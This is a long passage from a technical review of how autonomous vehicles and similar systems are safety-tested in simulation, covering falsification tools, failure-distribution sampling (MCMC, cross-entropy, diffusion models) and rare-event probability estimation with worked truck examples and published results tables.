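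Corso and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning can need many simulations and that its training can be fragile. It also normally needs access to the simulator's state, though a later version instead uses a network with memory that relies on the starting state and its own past disturbances. However, it can handle long runs and simulators with some randomness that the search does not control.

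### Which tools find failures fastest?

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition that compares falsification tools on shared problems. Teams run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused each violation, and an organiser then checks those inputs (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The problems include a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars, and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system.

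Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared the best tool from the 2025 competition with random search and with their own method, which uses a language model. Each method had ten attempts at each of 21 specifications. The table shows the average number of simulations in successful attempts, with the success rate where it was below ten out of ten:

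| Specification | Best 2025 tool | Language model | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 4.8 | 1.0 | No success |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 8.7 | No success | 923 (1 of 10) |
| Five cars keep gaps above 7.5 | 110.5 | 9.0 | 338.1 (7 of 10) |
| A timing rule for gaps between five cars | 31.4 | 17.1 | 28.5 |

Many of the problems are easy. Random search with uniformly drawn inputs succeeded in all ten attempts on 12 of the 21 specifications, and on the timing rule it needed fewer simulations than the best competition tool. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that tools in the 2024 competition had almost the same success rates but needed very different numbers of simulations.

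The tool FReaK was the best 2025 entry on 20 of the 21 specifications. It fits a simpler, linear model to the simulator, calculates which states that model can reach, and searches those states for the input with the lowest robustness. It then tries that input in the simulator. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

The language model gets the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs, including the moment when each came closest to a violation. It then proposes one new input. It ranked first or joint first on 14 specifications, and on six of them it succeeded on its first simulation every time. For the speed limit, for example, knowing what a throttle does is enough to suggest full throttle for the whole run, which takes the car to 120.2, just over the limit.

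Engineers can supply such knowledge by hand. Another tool, ATheNA, combines robustness with a scoring function that engineers write for each specification. For the first-gear rule, the weight on robustness was zero. Gears change in whole steps, so robustness probably gives a search little direction there. The language model failed on this rule too.

The language-model method's developers made this comparison themselves. They limited their method to 100 simulations per attempt, while the competition tools had 1,500, so its success rate might improve with more simulations. But the problems are public and may have been in the language model's training data.

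None of these problems is much like driving in a city. The transmission problem has two inputs, throttle and brake, and no other traffic. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) drops the problems that random search solves easily and adds two lane-keeping tests for an autonomous car. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that researchers already widely use language models to write driving scenarios, but usually with only a pass-or-fail result, which gives a search much less information to guide it. It is unclear whether the rankings would hold for a full driving system with hundreds of disturbances in each run.

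### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters, the search found no near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues say this could mean either that none was possible from that starting position or that the algorithm missed one. The competition results show how easily a search can miss a failure that exists. Random search missed the first-gear violation in nine of ten attempts and the language model missed it in all ten, although FReaK found it every time.

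If three million runs drawn at random from the nominal distribution produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound given by Corso and colleagues, is very loose for rare events and would require about 1.8 trillion runs for the same claim. The rule of three doesn't apply to a directed search, because its runs aren't drawn at random.

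Engineers can instead measure *coverage*, meaning how thoroughly the runs fill the space of possible disturbances. One measure, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Another, *star discrepancy*, is the largest difference between any region's share of the tested points and its share of the total volume. Subtracting the star discrepancy from one gives a coverage score.

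Tests with high coverage can still miss a small dangerous region. If the truck's errors range from −20 to 20 metres, the collisions occupy 0.6% of the volume. Leaving that region untested adds a difference of only 0.006, so a set of tests can score 99% on coverage without including a single collision.

Coverage also becomes impractical as runs get longer. Testing ten values of each error takes 1,000 runs for three seconds of driving, but 10⁵⁰ for fifty seconds. Measuring coverage of the simulator's states is more manageable, but many states may be unreachable, so nobody knows what score to expect from a thorough search. Corso and colleagues describe stopping when new runs no longer raise the score much. This may happen because the search has explored everything it can reach, or because it is stuck, as it would be if it never got past the truck's first reading.

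A more direct check is to plant a fault that causes a known, rare failure and see how often the search finds it. If the search finds the planted fault in only two of ten attempts, a single search that finds nothing in the real software is weak evidence that no similar fault exists. If it finds the planted fault every time, the evidence is stronger, but only for faults about as hard to find as the planted one.

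## What is the failure distribution, and how is it sampled?

When a search succeeds, engineers have a collision to study, but they can't tell from it what most collisions would look like. For that they need the *failure distribution*, which is the nominal distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to one:

p(τ | τ ∉ ψ) = p(τ) · 1{τ ∉ ψ} / P_fail

The indicator 1{·} gives every safe run a probability of zero. Dividing by the failure probability P_fail then scales up the probability of every failure by the same factor, so a collision that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. In the truck example, P_fail is about 7 in 10 million, so the factor is about 1.3 million.

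In the truck's failure distribution, each of the three sensor errors follows its usual bell curve with everything below a limit cut off, because the truck hits the car only if the errors exceed 5, 11 and 17 metres. The errors in a collision average 7.6, 12.8 and 18.3 metres. The most likely failure, with errors barely above the limits, reasonably represents the others.

### What one worst case leaves out

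In a larger problem, the most likely failure may be unlike most of the failures that occur. Suppose the truck can also collide because the car ahead brakes hard at a particular moment, and only one sequence of events leads to this, with a probability of 30 in 100 million. Suppose too that lagging tracking software can cause a collision through 500 slightly different sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The hard-braking sequence is then the most likely failure, but the lag accounts for 94% of the collisions from these two causes, so fixing only the most likely failure would prevent just 6% of them.

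Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sampled many disturbances that made a pole fall while a neural network was balancing it. Falls in one direction were much more likely than falls in the other. Some of the less likely falls began with a hesitation, so the network was probably better at resisting pushes in that direction. A search for the most likely failure would have found only a fall in the more likely direction.

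Nobody can write out the failure distribution of a full driving system, because nobody knows in advance which trajectories fail. Engineers can use samples from it instead. Aslett notes in *Sampling from Complex Probability Distributions* that random samples greatly simplify calculations that are otherwise intractable. For example, given 1,000 sampled collisions, an engineer can estimate the share that involve a lagging tracker by counting those that do.

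### Keeping only the failures

The simplest way to get samples is *rejection sampling*, which draws runs at random from the nominal distribution and discards the safe ones. The remaining runs follow the failure distribution exactly, whatever its shape. However, collecting 1,000 truck collisions this way would take about 1.3 billion runs.

Researchers still use rejection sampling to check faster methods on simulators that take little compute to run. For *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues needed 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million landings. They ran two billion landings, which would have taken a single processor core 520 days.

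### Walking from one failure to the next

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts from a known failure and moves to others through small random changes. At each step, the algorithm changes the current disturbances x slightly to get x′ and simulates the result. If x′ is safe, the algorithm rejects it. If x′ fails, the algorithm accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x′) / p(x)).

When the algorithm rejects a proposal, it stays at the current failure and counts that failure again. Over a long run, it visits each failure in proportion to that failure's probability. P_fail cancels in the acceptance ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed.

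Suppose the truck's current errors are 7, 13 and 18 metres. A change to 6, 14 and 18.5 metres still causes a collision but is 52% as likely, so the algorithm accepts it 52% of the time. It always rejects a change to 7, 13 and 16 metres, because the truck then brakes at the third reading.

This simple version needs a failure to start from. If safe runs separate two groups of failures, small changes will also never take it from one group to the other. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer therefore soften the condition. In place of a strict yes or no, they multiply each run's likelihood by a factor that shrinks with its distance from failure, Δ:

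p(x) · exp(−Δ² / 2ε)

Failures have Δ = 0 and keep their full weight. With ε = 0.1, a run that misses failure by one unit keeps 0.7% of its weight, so the algorithm can pass through it. With ε = 0.01, the same run keeps only about 2 parts in 10²², so the smoothed condition is almost as strict as the original. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well in their experiments. Engineers can discard the near misses afterwards without changing the relative weights of the failures.

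Softening also gives the target a slope towards failure, which *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses to make longer moves. It treats the current run as a ball on a landscape where more probable runs lie lower, gives the ball a random push, and proposes the point where it ends up.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Of 20,000 samples, 78% were collisions, compared with 17% for a form of MCMC that doesn't use gradients and 0.05% for random simulation. The other two methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found some in which the pedestrian changed course, including a few where the pedestrian walked into the car after it had stopped.

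Engineers can calculate the slope only if they can differentiate both the simulator and the driving software, which rules out most commercial systems. The truck would also make this difficult, because its smallest gap changes in steps and so has no slope.

Separate groups of failures remain a problem even with softening. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer start many chains from different points, which helps them find more groups but doesn't show how probable each group is. If ten chains settle in one group and ten in another, the two groups look equally probable, even if one is a hundred times as probable as the other.

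### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* fits a simple distribution q, such as a bell curve, to the failures. It starts with q equal to the nominal distribution p and repeats these steps:

1. Draw disturbances from q and simulate them.
2. Set a threshold that only the least robust runs fall below, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Refit q to those runs, giving each a weight of p(x)/q(x).
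4. Stop once the threshold reaches failure.

The weights correct for later rounds drawing from q instead of p. The aim is to minimise the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of ln p(x | failure) − ln q(x) over the failures. If q is a bell curve, the best fit has the same mean and spread as the failures.

For example, suppose the truck collides if a single sensor error exceeds 25 metres. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 metres, this happens about once in 3.5 million draws. In the first round, the largest 10% of errors exceed 6.4 metres and average 8.8. The second round draws from a bell curve fitted to those errors, so its errors are larger and the threshold rises to 11.4 metres. Later thresholds are 15.1, 18.2, 20.9 and 23.3 metres, and the seventh round reaches 25. With 1,000 draws a round, this takes about 7,000 draws, although chance would change these figures slightly.

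The method works badly when q has the wrong shape. Suppose an error below −25 metres is also dangerous, because the truck brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it. A single bell curve can cover one of the two groups of dangerous errors, or it can stretch over both, in which case most of the samples are harmless errors in between. Engineers can combine two bell curves, but they rarely know how many groups there are.

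A more flexible option is to choose each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. Ideally, the sampler multiplies the nominal probability of each disturbance by V(s′)/V(s), where V(s) is the chance of eventually failing from the current state s and s′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. In the original truck example, V is zero once the truck brakes, so the sampler would never draw a first error below 5 metres. Every run would fail, and the runs would follow the failure distribution exactly. But anyone who knew V for the starting state would already know the failure probability. Corso's thesis develops an approximation of this sampler, which was more efficient than standard sampling methods but may be limited by the number of possible states.

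### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the algorithm gradually mixes random noise z into each list of disturbances:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · z

The constants βₖ set how much noise each step adds. After enough steps, only noise is left. The network learns to reverse one step at a time, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new list of disturbances. It also takes a robustness value as input and learns which disturbances go with which values. Engineers can then request disturbances that should lead to a gap of 3 metres, or to a collision.

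At the start, the network has no collisions to learn from, so Delecki and colleagues use a threshold that falls in stages. They first simulate 10,000 runs drawn from the nominal distribution. If half of these have a smallest gap of 9 metres or less, the threshold is set at 9 metres. The algorithm then trains the network and uses it to generate 10,000 new lists of disturbances, with target gaps spread evenly between 0 and 9 metres. It simulates these to find the actual gaps. If half are 5 metres or less, the threshold falls to 5, and the algorithm retrains the network on the less robust runs collected so far. The process ends when the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure.

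Spreading out the targets keeps the algorithm from relying entirely on requests for collisions before it has seen many. On a small test problem, a version that didn't give the network robustness values needed eight rounds of training instead of four.

DiFS draws only its first batch of samples from the nominal distribution, then trains its network mostly on the network's own output. It doesn't use weights like those in the cross-entropy method, but its samples would still follow the failure distribution if the network were exactly right at every level of robustness. If the network starts to produce too many failures of one kind, however, no later step corrects the bias, so researchers have to check the results by experiment.

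### Density and coverage

Researchers compare the generated failures with a set of real ones from rejection sampling, where "real" means that they occur at random in the simulator. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two measures for this. Around each of the N real failures, draw a neighbourhood that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. For M generated failures:

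- *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, divided by k. It is low if the generated failures are unrealistic.
- *Coverage* is the share of the N neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. It is low if the sampler misses some kinds of failure.

Suppose half of the real failures are collisions from the left and half from the right, and a sampler reproduces only those from the left. Its density is about 1, but its coverage is about 0.5. A perfect sampler also has a density of about 1, but its coverage is about 0.97 when k is 5 and the two sets are equally large. Density can exceed 1 if the sampler concentrates on places where real failures are most common.

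Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on the lunar lander and on an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, among other problems. They compared it with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy method that used two bell curves:

| Problem | Method | Share of samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
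| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Adaptive stress testing caused the most lander failures, but they were nearly all alike, a problem called *mode collapse*. This is expected because the method is designed to find the most likely failure, not a representative set. The cross-entropy result is more informative because that method is designed to match the whole distribution. It found no lander failures, and its F-16 results varied widely between five repeats. A lander run has 400 disturbances and an F-16 run has 1,200, and bell curves probably can't describe failures in so many dimensions.

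### A four-way intersection

For each problem, Delecki and colleagues started every run from much the same situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models that can generate failures for any starting positions and speeds. In their simulation, an automated car enters a four-way intersection from the south, and another car arrives from one of the four roads. The automated car observes the other car's position and velocity 23 times, with random errors each time.

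To get real failures for comparison, they ran about 771 million random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks. These produced 5,020 collisions:

| Other car arrives from | Random runs | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.5 in a million |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 in a million |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 22 in a million |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92 in a million |

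They then trained a separate diffusion model for each road and compared it with the cross-entropy method:

| Other car arrives from | Method | Share of samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Diffusion | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| North | Diffusion | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| West | Diffusion | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
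| | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| East | Diffusion | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The south results are the most impressive. Random simulation needed about 690,000 runs per collision, while the diffusion model needed about five. The cross-entropy method found no collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the failures being spread out, with no obvious centre to fit a bell curve around.

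In the north scenario, choosing a sampler only by the share of runs that failed would have meant choosing the worse one. Cross-entropy caused collisions almost three times as often as the diffusion model, but its coverage was only about half as high because it produced too many collisions of a fairly rare kind and too few of two common kinds.

The diffusion model's failures were least varied in the west scenario. Its coverage there was 0.43, so more than half of the neighbourhoods contained no generated failure, although the failures it produced were mostly realistic. Density was high in every scenario, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but their claim that coverage was also high in every scenario seems too generous for the west, given that the same method reached 0.90 in the north.

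The sensor errors in the study are also far from realistic. Wang and colleagues chose the size of the errors to produce a reasonable number of failures. If the printed figure is right, the standard deviation is about 2.6 units in a simulator whose lanes are 0.04 units wide, so the sensor readings were almost useless to the car. The study is therefore good evidence about how well the methods sample a known distribution, but not about how real cars fail at intersections.

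### A commercial truck

Engineers can calculate density and coverage only if random simulation finds enough failures to compare against. For a well-developed driving system, it may find none. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, when they tested the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks and supported the research.

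In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in ahead of a truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. When the Intelligent Driver Model drove the truck, 40% of random runs ended in a collision. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the researchers tried adaptive stress testing and DiFS:

| Method | Runs | Share that collide | Average log-probability of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
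|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 3.1% corresponds to nine collisions. The DiFS share is far below the 67 to 69% in the lander and F-16 tests, probably in part because DiFS had only 1,000 training runs here, compared with a budget of 100,000 for each of those problems.

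The 94.6% measures how well the adaptive stress testing agent learned to cause collisions, and the 3.1% measures how well the DiFS network learned to generate dangerous errors, so neither is a crash rate. Only the random runs came from the nominal distribution, and none of the 2,000 ended in a collision. By the rule of three, this puts the collision probability below 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for this one scenario and assumed noise level.

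The log-probabilities measure how far the collisions are from normal operation. Each is the sum of the log probability densities of the errors at every time step, so a lower total means a less likely set of errors. At face value, an average collision from adaptive stress testing is hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than one from DiFS.

But the totals also depend on how long a run lasts, because each time step adds a term. For adaptive stress testing and DiFS, the sum stops at the collision. For random runs, which had no collisions, it continues to the end of the simulation. Warner and colleagues mention this difference but still describe the DiFS collisions as about as likely as random runs. The extra terms in the random runs make that comparison unsound, and an average per time step would be fairer. The comparison between adaptive stress testing and DiFS is more reliable, since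 both sums stop at impact. Run length alone could explain the gap between their totals only if the collisions from adaptive stress testing took almost twice as long to happen, which seems unlikely in the same cut-in scenario.

### Could the truck have avoided the collisions?

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine DiFS collisions by the braking the truck would have needed to avoid them. Four required braking above 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck could achieve, so Warner and colleagues called these collisions unavoidable. They counted the other five as planner failures. With only nine collisions, the 95% interval for the share that were planner failures is roughly 21 to 86%.

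Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on the moment from which it is judged. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds much earlier, at 2.24 seconds before impact. If the car swerved in at the last moment, the truck could not have avoided the collision. But if the car was already in the lane, the truck might have avoided it by braking earlier, and the planner would be partly at fault.

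### Is a better sensor always at least as safe?

Torc's real sensors have complicated errors that would be expensive to measure. Warner and colleagues therefore treated the nominal distribution as an upper limit on allowable sensor errors. They used a bell curve whose standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car, which gives 1.4 metres for a car 20 metres away. They argue that a sensor within this limit should make the truck at least as safe as the simulations suggest.

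The argument works if the better sensor differs only in the size of its errors and smaller errors are always safer. In the original truck example, reducing the standard deviation of independent errors from 5 to 4 metres makes collisions about 220 times rarer. But if the new sensor repeats the same error throughout each cut-in, the truck collides about once in 94,000 cut-ins, 14 times as often as with the old sensor, even though each reading is more accurate on average.

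The shape of the distribution matters too, because a sensor can have a smaller standard deviation but more extreme errors. A moderate error that looks plausible can also be more dangerous than a huge one, because some driving software slows down when a reading is obviously wrong. To support the claim, the requirement would have to limit the typical size of errors, how long they persist and how often extreme ones occur. Engineers would also need to check in simulation that the truck becomes safer as the errors shrink. Even then, the result would cover only errors in the nearest vehicle's position, and not, for example, a vehicle that the sensors miss completely.

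### Summarising failures

A few hundred lists of sensor errors are hard to learn from, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA first subtracts the average list from every failure. It then finds the pattern of errors over time that accounts for the most variation among the failures, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Engineers can then describe each failure approximately by how much of each pattern it contains.

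The researchers applied PCA to 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing and sorted the resulting patterns into three clusters. They converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an *eigenfailure*. When they fed the eigenfailures into the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tested. The largest values in the patterns came just before impact, so engineers could focus on the sensor readings at those moments.

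Clustering matters because the average error across collisions can be harmless. If half of the collisions happen when the car appears too far left and half when it appears too far right, the average error is zero. For errors along the road, the first three PCA patterns explained only 40% of the variation.

The main weakness is that these patterns describe the collisions that adaptive stress testing found, which may not be typical. To cause a collision, the errors had to shift the car's apparent position to the left, but the agent often shifted it to the right first, unnecessarily. Failures from DiFS would be a better starting point, although nine are too few. Delecki and colleagues applied PCA to DiFS samples for the lunar lander and found that failures fell into two groups, each with a roughly constant error in position and tilt that made the lander drift. Independent errors rarely line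 up like this, but a badly calibrated sensor would always produce a constant error.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, evolved temporal logic formulas that describe likely failures and can be put into words for engineers. In one scenario, an automated car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In the best formula, the oncoming car accelerates hard for the first 0.36 seconds, and 97% of the simulations that satisfied this formula ended in a collision. When the oncoming car starts from the same place at twice the speed, the best formula describes it switching on its turn signal but driving straight on, which caused a collision 99% of the time. An engineer can easily see from this formula that the automated car relies too much on turn signals.

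The formulas also depend on the nominal distribution. In a crosswalk scenario with small sensor errors, the best formula had the pedestrian walk at an almost constant speed and did not involve the sensors. When Corso and Kochenderfer made large sensor errors more likely and changed nothing else, the best formula included an error in the pedestrian's measured speed. An engineer would therefore look for a different fault depending on which noise model was right.

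A formula can reliably predict collisions but describe very few of them. For the truck, the formula "every error exceeds 17 metres" guarantees a collision, but only about one collision in 19,000 satisfies it, while all of them satisfy "the errors exceed 5, 11 and 17 metres in turn". The crosswalk formulas are even narrower, because they fix the pedestrian's acceleration at an exact value that real pedestrians would almost never match. Engineers can check whether a formula is too narrow by counting how many failures in a representative sample satisfy it.

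## How is a very small failure probability estimated?

Samples from the failure distribution show how a vehicle fails but not how often, because rescaling the distribution to sum to one removes the failure probability, P_fail. The simplest way to estimate P_fail is *direct simulation*, which draws N runs at random from the nominal distribution and divides the number of failures by N.

The number of failures varies by chance. If the true probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative error:

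√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Since N runs produce pN failures on average, that takes about 100/p runs. For the truck and the car that cuts in, this is about 130 million runs. If each run took a minute, one computer would need about 250 years.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from a proposal distribution q that produces failures more often, then corrects for the substitution. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

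P_fail = Σ p(τ) · 1{τ ∉ ψ} = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · 1{τ ∉ ψ}

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, with each failure given a *weight*, w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ). If a collision is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by N. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeats, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

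The error depends on how much the terms in the average vary. They would not vary if every run failed and every failure had the same weight. This requires q to be zero for safe runs and proportional to p for failures, which is the definition of the failure distribution. Every weight then equals P_fail, and a single run gives the exact answer. But engineers can't calculate that weight without knowing P_fail, so in practice they look for a proposal close to the failure distribution.

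Suppose the truck hits the car if a single sensor error exceeds 20 metres, or four standard deviations. Let x be the error in standard deviations. The chance that x exceeds 4 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so direct simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

An obvious proposal is a bell curve of the same width centred at 4. About half of its draws cause a collision, and the weights are

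w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x).

A draw of 4.2 has a weight of 0.00015, and a draw of 5 has one of 0.000006. The variance of a single term in the average is about 4.5 times the square of P_fail, so the relative error after N runs is √(4.5/N). Engineers need about 450 runs to reach a relative error of 10%, which is 7,000 times fewer than with direct simulation.

### Failures on the other side

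Now suppose that errors below −4 also cause a collision, because the truck brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it. The true probability doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers who don't know about these collisions would keep the proposal centred at 4. The chance that any of their 450 draws falls below −4 is about 3 in 10 trillion, so they will almost certainly report the old value of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, give or take 10%.

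The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of draws too rare to see in practice. A draw of −4 has a weight of e²⁴, or about 26 billion, so a set of 450 runs that included one would give an estimated probability of about 59 million. Averaged over enough repeats, these huge estimates make up for the shortfall in the others. Reducing the true error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs with this proposal. The reported error bar is small because engineers calculate it from the same 450 draws that missed the second group.

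An estimator can give consistent results that are far too low. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested several estimators on a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. A version of the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten repeats of 50,000 runs each, its estimates averaged 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. On an aircraft collision avoidance problem, the estimates from a method based on reinforcement learning were 91% too low, with a spread of 10 points.

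### Checking for missed failures

Repeating the estimate with a different proposal may not reveal the error. A proposal centred at −4 would also give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the two estimates would agree even though both were half the true value. Engineers need to compare the failures as well as the estimates. If they noticed that the two proposals produced different collisions, they could draw from both and get the right answer.

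Another check is to average the weights of all the runs, including the safe ones. The average should be close to 1. With the proposal centred at 4, the average over 450 draws is usually only about 0.2, because hardly any draws land near zero, where most real errors are. The low average correctly shows that the runs cover little of the nominal distribution, but it also occurs when there are no failures below −4 and the estimate is right.

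A wider proposal, such as a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 4, is safer because it finds both groups. It needs about 1,750 runs for a 10% error. However, each further disturbance that engineers widen in this way multiplies the number of runs by about 2.9, even if that disturbance has no effect on failures. A driving simulation can easily have hundreds of disturbances, and widening just ten more raises the total to about 70 million runs, compared with 1.6 million for direct simulation.

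Engineers can also use direct simulation to check for missed failures. By the rule of three, if 95,000 runs from the nominal distribution include no failure below −4, engineers can be 95% confident that failures there are no more probable than the group they already know about. This check works wherever the missed failures are, provided engineers can recognise them as new, but it takes about 200 times as many runs as the original estimate.

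### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't require choosing a proposal. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. To estimate the probability that x > 4, engineers could use thresholds of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4. The probability of passing the first is 0.1. The probability of passing each later threshold, given that x passed the one before, is also 0.1, except for the last, where it is 0.32. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

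To estimate the first factor, engineers draw 1,000 errors and count how many exceed 1.28. They copy the survivors until they have 1,000 again, then use Markov chain Monte Carlo to vary the copies while keeping them all above the threshold. They repeat this at each level. If the samples at each level were independent, getting a 10% error in the final estimate would take about 19,000 draws in total. The real number is higher because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

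In traffic, the thresholds are levels of robustness. If robustness falls steadily towards both groups of failures, samples from both can survive. Splitting is more likely to miss failures that look safe until the last moment. Splitting also needs intermediate levels, and the original truck example has few because robustness there changes only in steps.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduces an algorithm that replaces the hard thresholds with soft ones. At each stage, the algorithm multiplies a run's nominal likelihood by e^(−βd), where d is the run's distance from failure. β starts at zero and rises from stage to stage, so near misses gradually lose weight. The algorithm uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to move the samples towards failure, which requires gradients from the simulator or from a simpler model fitted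 to it.

If Z_k is the total weight of all runs at stage k, the failure probability is the product of the ratios Z_k/Z_{k−1}, multiplied by a correction for the near misses that remain in the final stage. The algorithm estimates each ratio from samples of both stages, using a "bridge" distribution between them. The estimate is more accurate when the stages overlap, so a neural network transforms each stage's distribution to be close to a standard normal distribution.

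In theory, the cost grows with the square of ln p, so going from a probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes the problem 4 times as expensive, compared with 10,000 times for direct simulation. This assumes a large number of samples that move freely through the space. The table shows the typical relative error over ten repeats, when all methods had the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem:

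| Problem | Failure probability | Direct simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusty wind | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing game, first driver | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than direct simulation on the hill because the failures lie in a thin, curved region where copied samples struggle to move.

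The racing game shows why these estimates are useful. Its two neural-network drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to score 150 or less. The reference probabilities for the two drivers are uncertain by about 14% and 23%, because they come from 2 million direct runs with roughly 50 and 19 failures. The racing errors in the table therefore include only the variation between repeats, not any consistent bias.

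### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

When each simulation is slow, engineers can fit a fast *surrogate model* to a few hundred results and use it to estimate the failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process that predicts the chance of failure for any input. Each round adds three simulations: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe runs and failures, and one drawn from the predicted failures. The first two choices also favour inputs that are likely in normal operation, though this preference fades over time.

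At the end, the surrogate classifies every point on a fine grid of inputs. The estimate is the share of the nominal probability that falls on points classified as failures.

The main experiment tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was a missed runway. The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, whereas direct simulation with the same number of images would be expected to produce about 6 misses. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 images, but Moss and colleagues had no true value to compare it with. Direct simulation with about 17,000 images would have given them that value to within 10%.

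The true values were known for simpler test problems. One had two separate failure regions and a limit of 90 simulations. Using all three ways of choosing inputs together gave an average error of 3.6%. The error was 25% without exploring uncertain inputs, and 94% with boundary refinement alone, because that method tends to concentrate on one region.

Like Bayesian optimisation, this method works poorly with many inputs. Moss and colleagues used a grid of 500 by 500 points for two inputs. A grid this fine would require 125 million points for the truck's three sensor errors, and a full driving scene would require too many to be practical. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

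### Training traffic to cause crashes

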